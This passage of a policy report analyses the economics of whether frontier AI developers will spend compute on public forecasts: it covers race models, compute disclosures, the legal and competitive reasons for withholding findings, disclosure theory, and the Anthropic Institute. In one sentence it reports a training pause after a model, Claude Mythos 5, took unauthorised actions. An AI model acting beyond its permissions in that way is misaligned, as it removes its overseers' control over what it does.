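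Gan presents these numbers as an illustration. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the model would reproduce the assumed 50 percent share for research. The model therefore shows how intense the race would have to be for developers to choose that share despite so much danger, but it can't show that the real race is this intense. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed to 25 percent, the requirement for accepting a month's delay falls from 8.3 points to 1.7.

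None of these models includes public analysis. As with safety work, a developer that does public analysis slows itself down while its rivals continue at full speed. But safety work can make a developer's own AI systems less dangerous even if nobody else reacts to it, whereas a forecast does good only if somebody acts on it. If governments act on it, they may make a rule that slows every developer equally, which a single developer can't achieve by being careful.

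Judging by the models, spending compute on public analysis would also reduce a developer's chance of winning much less if its rivals did the same. In Gan's contest, only the differences between arrival dates affect who wins. If all three developers gave up the same share of their research compute, all would be delayed equally and none would lose ground.

### What a delay costs

In Gan's calibration, if a developer devotes half of its computing to capability research and the takeoff lasts 18 months, devoting one more percentage point would end the takeoff 0.11 months, or about three days, sooner. Moving a percentage point from capability research to public analysis throughout the takeoff would therefore delay the developer by about three days.

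The delay is small for two reasons. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles its pace, so each addition of computing speeds research less than the one before. A developer's total computing also doubles every six months, so a developer that falls behind has more chips for each later step. Even cutting research from 50 percent of computing to 25 percent delays the end of the takeoff only from month 18 to about month 22.

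A three-day delay could still decide a close race. If two developers were level and the first to finish won nearly everything, neither would want to accept that delay. Progress also speeds up during the takeoff, so the second half of the distance takes only about three months. At the pace of the final weeks, a developer covers about 4 percent of the whole distance in three days.

Gan's own contest is less extreme. A month's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a delay of 0.11 months lowers them by less than 1 percent. If three developers started level and one spent compute on the analysis, its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 percent to 33.1 percent.

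A delay of a few days can carry a large or small race premium, depending on the size of the prize. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion and the developer spends $50 billion a year on computing, both invented figures. A drop of almost 0.2 percentage points in its chance of winning costs the developer $1.9 billion in expectation. Using 1 percent of its computing for public analysis over 18 months costs another $750 million. The race premium is then about 2.5, so the developer would treat each dollar of computing as if it cost $3.50. If the prize were worth $100 billion, the premium would be only about 0.25.

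This calculation also assumes that the developer ignores the danger of going faster. In Gan's equilibrium, each developer does so much research that the danger from doing slightly more would cancel out the advantage, so a small cut would leave the developer almost no worse off. Real developers probably fall between these two cases, since they worry about catastrophes but may put the probability well below 75 percent.

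Taking the computing hours from customers would not delay research. In Gan's model the developer would lose nothing by doing this, because the payoffs leave out revenue from customers, but a real developer would lose sales. If it divides its chips sensibly, the last hour it sells to customers should be worth about as much to it as the last hour it spends on research, since otherwise it would move some hours from one to the other. It would therefore probably not lose much less by taking hours from customers than by taking them from research.

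Companies could run public analysis on idle chips. To show how companies might disclose their use of computing, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that uses 64 percent for capability research and 19 percent for customers, while 7 percent sits idle. Some idle time is unavoidable because chips break and need maintenance. But a simulation of treaty talks can usually wait until chips are free, whereas customers want answers immediately.

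A single study also needs far less computing than a percentage point for 18 months. If the slowdown forecast used 1 percent of a developer's computing for three weeks, Gan's equations imply a delay of two to five hours, depending on when it ran. If it cost $5 million, at a company spending $50 billion a year on computing, the delay would be less than an hour. The threat of losing the race is therefore a poor reason to refuse one forecast, though a better reason to refuse a permanent programme. The premium on each hour is still the same for both. At a premium of 2.5, the developer would see a $5 million forecast spent entirely on computing as costing $17.5 million, and would have to expect at least that much back.

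Developers have accepted or offered delays much longer than three days for other reasons. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. It was the second leading developer to disclose such a pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Amodei later offered to delay the next training run by at least six weeks. Both cases make it hard to argue that a developer could not survive losing three days, but neither shows that a developer would give up time for public analysis. A company that pauses after an incident is protecting itself and may have little choice.

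In Gan's model, a developer could even have a selfish reason to spend computing on public analysis. Its expected payoff under the common rule is about 3.3 times its payoff in the race, mainly because it is much more likely to avoid a catastrophe. Giving up a percentage point of its computing lowers its payoff by about 0.3 percent, even if it ignores the reduction in danger from its own slower research. It would gain by using that percentage point for analysis that raised the chance of the common rule by as little as 0.13 percentage points. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the required increase is about a third of a percentage point.

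This falls far short of showing that real developers would spend compute on public analysis. A developer would have to believe that the danger is real and that it could influence governments, and it could not be sure in advance that honest analysis would favour the rule. Its rivals would also benefit just as much from the rule without spending any compute, so each developer might wait for another to do the analysis.

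### How people behave when they are losing

A premium that depends on beliefs and fears may change as a race goes on. Fernández Domingos and Han tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Participants played in pairs, and each chose Safe or Unsafe development every round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step. An Unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying the race. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

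Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people who generally disliked risk would choose Unsafe less often. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent.

The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions by 338 participants was that people responded to their opponents. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third.

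The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose an Unsafe move is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was statistically significant when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.113). If a player had just made an Unsafe move, being behind did not make another one more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han had not predicted these patterns, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

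The game also differs from a developer's choice because only the player who took a risk could suffer the setback, so the experiment did not test whether people would give up speed to help the public. Still, if companies respond to rivals as the players responded to opponents, a developer will be more willing to spare chips for public analysis after a rival has done so, and less willing after a rival announces a large new training run. The race premium would then depend partly on what developers expect their rivals to do.

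### How developers have divided their computing

Developers rarely disclose how they use their chips. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gave some figures on how much of its AI research was done by AI systems, how well it supervised its AI agents, and how it allocated its computing. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic called computing "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and thought it could therefore be important in any agreement to slow AI development.

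In the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's computing for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the computing for the part of that work led by AI systems. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic did not count work that improved both safety and capability, or the computing used by classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic also noted that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the percentages do not measure its overall safety effort.

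IT之家's account of the categories mentions safety research but not forecasting or policy analysis. Some public analysis might count as safety research and some might fall outside research and development, so the 6 percent is neither an estimate of Anthropic's spending on public analysis nor an upper limit on it. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the post, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, outsiders could verify such numbers only if Anthropic also published its categories and someone reran its sorting method on a random sample.

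Anthropic has stronger private reasons to fund safety research than public analysis, because unsafe models are bad for its own business. If a company that often warns about the dangers of AI devotes 6 percent of its research computing to safety, it would be surprising if it devoted a comparable share to forecasts for governments. But Anthropic's caveat about safety research applies to forecasts too. A small share of the chips could support a lot of analysis, and a shortage of expert staff might limit the work before a shortage of chips did.

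Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated to slow down. That is consistent with a race making it harder to spare compute for safety research, but a limit on capability research would raise safety's share of the total even if nobody did any more safety research.

OpenAI's experience suggests that promising a team a specific amount of computing may not ensure that the team gets it. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024, after the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved it, Fortune reported that the team had never received that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get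 computing. A group writing forecasts for outsiders would have had a weaker claim on the same chips, since OpenAI had publicly described the team's problem as essential to its own plans.

Competition can also lead developers to delay projects meant to make money. In December 2025, after Google released a strong new model, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, told employees to focus on improving ChatGPT and delay work on advertising and on shopping and health assistants, according to press reports of an internal memo. The memo seems to have been about staff attention at least as much as chips. But a developer that postpones advertising because of a rival may well postpone free public analysis too.

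### Promises to redirect AI labour

The amounts could become much larger as AI systems take over the work of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, said in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all planned to rely increasingly on AI systems to make later ones safe. She hoped the companies would also use AI systems for wider protective work, such as finding security flaws, preparing for pandemics, and helping people negotiate and make better collective decisions. This last group includes much of what this report calls public analysis.

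Cotra thought that if the developers' plan failed, it would most likely be because they had not redirected enough labour. Wiblin, who interviewed her, noted that no developer had committed to redirecting a particular fraction. They would have to redirect it just when AI was speeding up AI research, which would make an hour of research most valuable in the race. Cotra imagined a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable workers that assigned only 100 of them to safety. That might be more people than had worked on safety before, but only 0.1 percent of the total.

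Anthropic's 12 percent, measured nine months later, is over a hundred times that share. This is somewhat reassuring, but Cotra was describing a later stage, when AI systems do most of the research and may be improving very quickly. In August 2026, Claude led only about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development. The 12 percent also covers only safety research, not the wider protective work she had in mind.

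Cotra expected AI systems to be worse at policy design and negotiation than at programming, partly because of the difference in feedback that Finnveden described. A developer might therefore also have to spend compute on improving its models at this work before it could redirect them to it. Cotra suggested that companies gradually increase the share of AI labour used for protective work, so that they would not have to make one enormous change in the middle of a race.

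A race could also make analysis more expensive for outsiders who want to pay for it themselves. Cotra pointed out that developers, if they were still willing to sell access to their best models, might charge as much as the chips would be worth to them for training. That price would include the extra value that a race gives to computing power.

Developers would lose less ground to competitors by spending compute on public analysis if they all limited themselves at once. Wiblin asked whether they could sign a contract to spend half of their computing on safety, so that none would lose its position. Cotra answered that this would probably conflict with antitrust law. A government could require it instead, but would need inspectors with enough technical knowledge to decide what counted as safety. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026, sets no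 limit on the speed of development.

Larsen and Dean propose such a limit. Companies would regularly disclose how they used their computing, independent auditors would check the disclosures, and companies would move computing from capability research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap beginning in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. A developer that had reached its cap could not use another hour of computing for capability research, so it would not fall behind in the race by spending that hour on public analysis. It would still lose whatever customers would have paid for the hour, and the analysis would still mostly benefit other people.

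Such a cap would need rules about what counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose some in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let companies disguise capability research as something else, and they consider activities that need little computing too small to matter. That would probably include a single forecast. Training a model to forecast better is harder to classify, because the same training might also make it better at planning research.

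## Why developers may keep useful analysis to themselves

Low revenue and scarce chips discourage developers from making forecasts. A developer that has made one can publish it for almost nothing, but may lose money as a result. Suppose a developer spent $5 million on the slowdown forecast and found that a 90-day wait would prevent far more harm than a 60-day one. If publishing the forecast makes a 90-day law one percentage point more likely, and the law would cost the developer $2 billion, then its expected loss from publishing is $20 million. That is four times what the forecast cost, and a bigger forecasting budget would not remove this reason to withhold it.

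Publishing an analysis can show rivals a developer's plans or how good its models are, give regulators grounds to act, and give plaintiffs a document to use in court. A developer that worries only about rivals can publish late or leave out some details. If it worries about regulators, it has to keep the conclusion itself secret. If it worries about courts, it may be safest not writing the analysis at all, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents.

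### What rivals can learn from a forecast

A developer estimating how much ground outsiders would gain during a slowdown would draw on what it knows about its unreleased models and training schedule. If it published the estimate, a rival could infer some of that information. The rival could also use the forecast to plan, for example, when to build a data centre.

Companies face a similar choice over scientific research. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) examines how publicly traded American companies respond when others use their science, using data on about 800,000 scientific publications from 1980 to 2015. Patents cite scientific papers, so the economists could count how often a company's papers were cited in its own patents and in its rivals' patents.

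Companies produced more research when their own inventors used it, and less when rivals did. Over the period, both a company's own inventors and its rivals cited its research more often, but citations by rivals grew faster. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may be related to a shift in corporate spending from research towards development, which turns existing knowledge into products. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*, American businesses spent $337 billion on research and development in 2018, but only a fifth of it went to research.

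The study counts publications, so a fall could mean that a company did less research or published less of it, and readers lose out either way. But the comparison with public analysis is imperfect, because a rival that patents an improvement on a company's chemistry can take its customers, while a rival that reads a forecast of a trade ministry's behaviour gains no product. Fear of rivals should therefore matter most for forecasts about AI itself, which developers are also unusually well placed to make.

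Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, openly shared much of its early research. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind had toughened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting from them. Scientists also found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

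A six-month delay is tolerable for many scientific papers, but it would make a forecast about a treaty worthless if the negotiations ended in three months.

Secrecy can also hurt the developer, because researchers who want to publish can go elsewhere. In August 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported figures from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff. The number of researchers and engineers DeepMind hired for each one who left fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers thought that tighter publication rules might have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. But current and former staff also mentioned large cash offers, falling morale and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public, so the rules may explain only a little of the decline.

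### Findings that invite regulation

The oil company ExxonMobil had forecasts that pointed towards regulation of its main product. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) scored every global temperature projection they could find in company scientists' work from 1977 to 2003. They found 16, in seven internal memos and five peer-reviewed papers. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, usually with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from other people's work.

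Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019, and called it accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain the difference. Ten of the 16 projections passed. A good climate model's projection can still be wrong if its users misjudge how much carbon dioxide people will emit. A second test adjusted for this, and 12 passed. Some of the 16 were high and low versions of the same forecast. When the researchers treated each graph or table as one forecast, ten of 12 passed the first test. The share that passed ranges from 63 to 83 percent, depending on the method.

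On average, the projections showed warming of 0.20°C per decade, about the same as projections by independent scientists. The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 100 percent means perfect agreement and zero means no better than predicting no change. The average score was 67 percent, while the forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent.

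Exxon marked a 1982 briefing that contained one of these projections for authorised company use only. *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be* (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023) reports that in 1999 the company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or more often, sheer speculation". His successor called the models "not competent" in 2013. A company spokesman, Todd Spitler, replied that those who say "Exxon Knew" are wrong, that the company's understanding developed along with that of other scientists, and that its research produced more than 150 papers, 50 of them peer-reviewed. Two of the study's three researchers have given expert input to lawsuits over climate damage, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record.

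Spitler's reply is partly right, since ExxonMobil did publish some of its best forecasts, including one in a 1985 paper that had a skill score of 99 percent. Governments could also get equally good forecasts from universities and public laboratories. They mainly lacked a frank public statement from ExxonMobil that it agreed with those forecasts, which opponents of regulation would have found hard to dismiss. A frontier developer's forecast could matter more than ExxonMobil's did, because it might contain evidence from unreleased models that outsiders lack, and because a warning about a product is especially convincing when it comes from the seller. For the same reasons, publishing the forecast could hurt the developer more.

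OpenAI seems to have been in a similar position with its research on jobs. In December 2025 Wired reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing findings on AI's economic harms, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* noted that the team's head reported to the executive in charge of global affairs, a former political adviser known for damage control.

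OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesman said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team's rigorous analysis helped policymakers and the public. In an internal message, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects, but added that it was "not just a research institution" and that people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* describes the message as a call to build solutions as well as publish research. OpenAI has since brought in outside economists part-time to lead their own work.

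None of these accounts identifies a finished study that OpenAI blocked, and they rely heavily on anonymous sources, so it is hard to say how much the public missed. The team did publish a finding that AI saves the average user 40 to 60 minutes a day. If the allegation is true, legislators may see findings like this one but not equally careful ones about lost jobs, which may leave them with a less accurate picture than if they had seen neither.

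A developer that wants regulation has the opposite temptation. Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable rules. Whether or not that was fair, a company that supports a slowdown has more reason to publish a forecast that an agreement would hold than a forecast that it would collapse within months. If each developer chooses which forecasts to release, readers might see alarming ones from Anthropic and reassuring ones from its rivals, even if the companies had all reached similar conclusions.

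### Documents that plaintiffs can use

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has studied how its products affect young users. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed some of its internal research. Former researchers say the company responded by tightening control over such work. The Star's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports allegations by current and former employees that Meta used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive studies.

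Cayce Savage led research on the safety of young people using Meta's virtual-reality headsets until 2023. Savage told a Senate subcommittee that Meta assigned a lawyer to decide what Savage could study and to make sure that no report would create "risk" if it became public (*Statement of Cayce Savage*, 2025). Savage wanted to measure how often children came to harm in virtual reality, but testified that Meta did not allow it. The checks became stricter over time, and Savage doubted that reports from early 2022 would have been acceptable a year later.

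Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court found that Meta's lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work to reduce the company's liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*. A company can usually keep its lawyers' advice secret, but Williams applied an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta called the discussions routine and appropriate and said it had not deleted or destroyed any findings, as Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* also reported.

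Not every judge has agreed with Williams. In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to apply the exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users, according to *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026). According to *Case Updates* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), the District's Court of Appeals let Williams's ruling stand in July because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", which is a demanding standard for overturning a ruling.

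In 2020, before Haugen's disclosure, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those people reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, according to internal documents in a lawsuit by American school districts (Carrier Management, 2025). The school districts say Meta then stopped the project and did not publish the result. Meta says it stopped the study because the methods were flawed (HackerNoon, *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*).

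The result reached the public anyway, because the school districts obtained the documents through the courts. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end a trial over teenage social media addiction and settle claims by 47 states. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) had reported in July that Meta was appealing a verdict against it in Los Angeles. Nobody outside the negotiations can say how much of the $17 billion was due to internal research. But a lawyer advising an AI company could reasonably conclude that studying harm and withholding the findings is riskier than publishing early or never studying it.

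Companies already get advice of this kind. The *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, from business groups supporting Meta, cites a guide by an association of company lawyers titled "Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell".

Legal risk could discourage a frontier developer from making forecasts privately as well as from publishing them. Suppose its staff write a memo estimating a 5 percent chance that criminals will use its next model to shut down a hospital network. If the company releases the model and criminals do so, the hospitals' lawyers will use the memo to argue that the company knew of the risk. Without the memo, they would have to argue that it should have known, which is often harder to prove. The legal risk is much lower for forecasts of what governments will do, since nobody can sue a developer because China rejected a treaty. The slowdown forecast would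 contain both kinds of prediction, and the developer's lawyers would worry most about the estimate of how likely a disaster is without an agreement.

### Whether silence gives a company away

According to a classic argument in economics, companies cannot gain much from hiding bad news. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981, in "The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality" and "Good News and Bad News". If buyers know that a seller has information, and the seller cannot lie about it, they will assume the worst when it says nothing, so the seller has a reason to disclose what it knows.

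Suppose a developer has estimated the chance that its next model will cause a serious accident. The estimate is 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, and regulators who haven't seen it consider all four equally likely. The developer wants regulators to assume the lowest number possible. If it always kept quiet, they would assume the average, 25 percent, so a developer that found 10 or 20 percent would do better to publish. Regulators would then know that a silent developer had found 30 or 40 percent and would assume 35, so a developer that found 30 would publish too. Only a developer that found 40 would have nothing to gain by publishing, and regulators could infer its estimate from its silence.

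This reasoning fails if regulators are unsure whether the developer made an estimate at all, as Ronald Dye showed in "Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information" (1985). Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that it did, and that a developer without an estimate can't prove it has none. Many silent developers then have no estimate, and regulators still put the risk for those at 25 percent. Averaged over all silent developers, including any hiding an estimate of 30 or 40 percent, the regulators' figure is about 28 percent. A developer that found a risk of 30 percent now does better by staying silent, and one that found 40 percent does much better.

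| Chance, in regulators' view, that an estimate exists | Results the developer publishes | Risk that regulators assume if it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10, 20 and 30 | 40% |
| 90% | 10, 20 and 30 | 35% |
| 50% | 10 and 20 | 28% |
| 10% | 10 and 20 | 26% |

In this example, a developer that found a 30 percent risk publishes its estimate only if regulators think there is more than a two-thirds chance that an estimate exists. If regulators put that chance at 10 percent, they treat a developer that found a 40 percent risk and withholds its estimate almost exactly like one that never estimated the risk.

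The last row is probably closest to the usual situation for strategic analysis. Legislators have little idea whether OpenAI or Google has simulated a treaty, whereas car buyers know that a manufacturer has tested its brakes. Anthropic's published compute figures are a small step towards showing outsiders what work exists. Before Haugen's disclosure, few people outside Meta knew what its researchers had found. Afterwards senators knew what to ask for, and in September 2025 a bipartisan group demanded all of Meta's internal research on the safety of users under 13, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

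Silence is also hard to interpret when a company has an innocent reason for it. Suppose regulators are certain that the estimate exists, but publishing it would help rivals, which the developer considers as bad as regulators assuming a risk six percentage points higher. A developer that found a risk of 30 percent could lower regulators' assumption from 35 percent to 30 by publishing. That five-point gain is too small to justify helping rivals, so it stays quiet, as does a developer that found 40 percent. A real need to keep secrets from rivals can therefore protect a company that mainly wants to hide something from regulators.

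The argument also works only if readers know which result the developer would dislike. This is clear for accident risks but not for the slowdown forecast. A low estimate of the chance that China would comply might help a developer argue against a law in Washington but weaken its case for a voluntary agreement among companies. If the developer publishes nothing, a legislator cannot tell whether to raise or lower their own estimate.

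Even where a company's silence would suggest that it has bad findings, the company can avoid having any by not doing the research. According to Savage's testimony, Meta said in 2023 that it had no record of large numbers of underage headset users, and this was true because it had purposely avoided collecting the data. Disclosure laws could give companies the same reason to avoid research if the laws covered only the studies that companies chose to run.

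### When publishing makes a race more dangerous

Withholding a forecast does not always harm the public. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, telling teams how close they were could make them all less careful. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines how much that result depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins.

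Their model keeps the same trade-off between safety and score, but the racers are two states, each with a random capability between 0 and a maximum. The losing state suffers as much as the winner from a disaster and gains less if there is none.

A state whose score is higher by g wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mg)), where m measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.3, a state wins 57 percent of the time when m is 1, 86 percent when m is 6, and almost always when m is 20. The model by Armstrong and colleagues is the extreme case in which m is infinite and the state with the higher score always wins.

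Publishing both states' capabilities can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on how close the states are. If one is far ahead, it can be careful without much risk of losing, and the laggard has little to gain by taking risks. If they are close, each cuts back on safety to get ahead. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, where capabilities run up to 1.44 and losing to a rival is almost as bad as a disaster, public information makes a disaster less likely than private information does when m is below about 6, and more likely when m is above that.

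Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have slowed the American build-up. But the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed that the Soviet space programme was further along than American leaders had thought, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. These examples show that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common.

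It is unclear how much a lead affects who wins the race between AI developers. When m is 6 in the plotted example, a state with an average lead would win about 95 percent of the time if both were equally careful. In Gan's model, where a month's lead multiplies a developer's odds by about 1.08, a developer would need a lead of more than three years for the same chance of beating one rival. If Gan's figure is roughly right, publishing capabilities would usually make the race safer. But Gan chose that figure to fit an assumed research budget, and a developer that expects AI to start improving itself very quickly may think that a lead of a few weeks would decide the race.

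The model also includes a case in which neither state knows even its own capability. This is never more dangerous than the case in which each state knows only its own, because a state that learns it is weak takes more risks to catch up. Foresight about its own position could therefore be useful to a developer but increase the danger if the developer keeps it private.

These results apply to facts about who is ahead, which are only part of the slowdown forecast. The chance that each government would still comply after a year, and the terms on which an agreement depends, reveal little about any developer's models. A developer worried about speeding up the race could publish those parts and show its estimate of each company's position only to officials. If it withheld the whole forecast, citing the danger of a race, outsiders would have to rely on its own account of what the forecast contained.

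## The case that reputation and mission will pay for public analysis

A developer may benefit from publishing a forecast even if the forecast earns no money. A hospital choosing between two similar models may prefer the company that has been frank about its products' faults. A good economist may join a company that lets its researchers publish. Legislators who have relied on a developer's figures for a year will probably call that developer when they draft a law. Some founders and employees would also pay for public analysis simply because they want governments to make good decisions.

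Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the commercial part of this case in March 2026, when he took charge of the company's new think tank, the Anthropic Institute. According to Hayden Field's *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, Clark said that "people tend to buy trust" and that Anthropic had always seen its safety work, including reporting on its own systems, as a "profit center".

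The claim about recruits has some support from other industries. In "Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?" (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same young biologists and found that companies offered less pay when they let researchers publish and take part in outside science. Frontier developers pay so much that even a small discount could cover the cost of a research group. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that Anthropic's staff care about its values, but argues that the company is under strong pressure to *appear* to share its employees' values and that nobody knows what it would do when it mattered most. Employees are harder to fool than customers, though, because they can see which studies the company never released.

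As for mission, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its share prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial stake will elect most of the directors. The seven founders will jointly cast 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, so their own wishes will matter a lot. OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. This legal form makes it easier for directors to defend spending on public analysis, but doesn't oblige them to spend any particular amount. In Delaware, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue over how directors strike the balance, so a ministry that wanted a forecast could not sue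 to get one.

### How much reputation has to add

In the square-root model, reputation raises the capture share, a. A developer with a race premium of r spends (a/(1 + r))² times the best amount, so doubling a quadruples its spending. The table also gives society's net gain as a percentage of the gain at the best amount.

| Capture share, including reputation | Spending with no race, relative to the best amount | Net gain with no race | Net gain with a race premium of 1 |
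|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 36% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% | 28% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

If a developer starts with a capture share of 10 percent, reputation has to raise that share to about 29 percent for society to get half of the possible gain. With a race premium of 1, the share has to reach about 59 percent. An increase from 10 to 20 percent only offsets the premium.

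These increases are large, but the sums can be small for a company of Anthropic's size. In the earlier example, where the best amount was $100 million, a developer with a 29 percent share spends about $9 million and gets back $17 million, and keeping one big customer could be worth that much.

Mission has a similar effect. If a developer's leaders value each dollar that reaches other people at θ dollars, they act as if their capture share were a + θ(1 − a) instead of a. Leaders who capture 10 percent and value a stranger's dollar at 20 cents behave like leaders who capture 28 percent. But a sense of mission can also increase the race premium. A founder who believes the world will be safer if their own company leads will see an hour taken from capability research as a loss to humanity as well as to the company.

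Another assumption of the model is that reputation grows with the benefit of the analysis. If customers notice only whether a company has a respectable research institute, the first $10 million spent on it may bring nearly all of the gain in reputation, and the next $10 million almost none. Concern for reputation would then lead the company to fund a modest institute but not to expand it, however valuable the next study might be.

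### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic launched the Institute on March 11, 2026, as Ekpotu (2026) reported in *Anthropic Launches Institute to Examine AI’s Impact on Jobs, Security, and Society*. It combined three existing teams. One stress-tests models for dangerous abilities, one studies how people use AI, and one tracks AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The Institute began with about 30 people, and Clark expected the number to double every year. The launch came days after Anthropic sued the US government for blacklisting it, though Clark said the plans for the Institute were much older.

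In its launch statement for the Institute, Anthropic promised to report candidly on what it learned from information that only the builders of frontier systems have, and said that the Institute was working on forecasting AI progress. The research agenda, *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute* (Anthropic, 2026), followed on May 7. It includes a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, an exercise to test how AI company leaders, boards and governments make decisions. It also covers what could serve as a crisis hotline for AI, like the one between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War, and who should have the power to slow an intelligence explosion. Anthropic also wants measures of AI research that could give early warning of one.

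Some of these questions are awkward for a company that sells AI. For example, Anthropic asks whether developers and governments could slow AI's spread through particular industries, much as central banks use interest rates to restrain inflation, and whether doing so would benefit the public. A group that existed only to improve the company's image would probably have left that question out.

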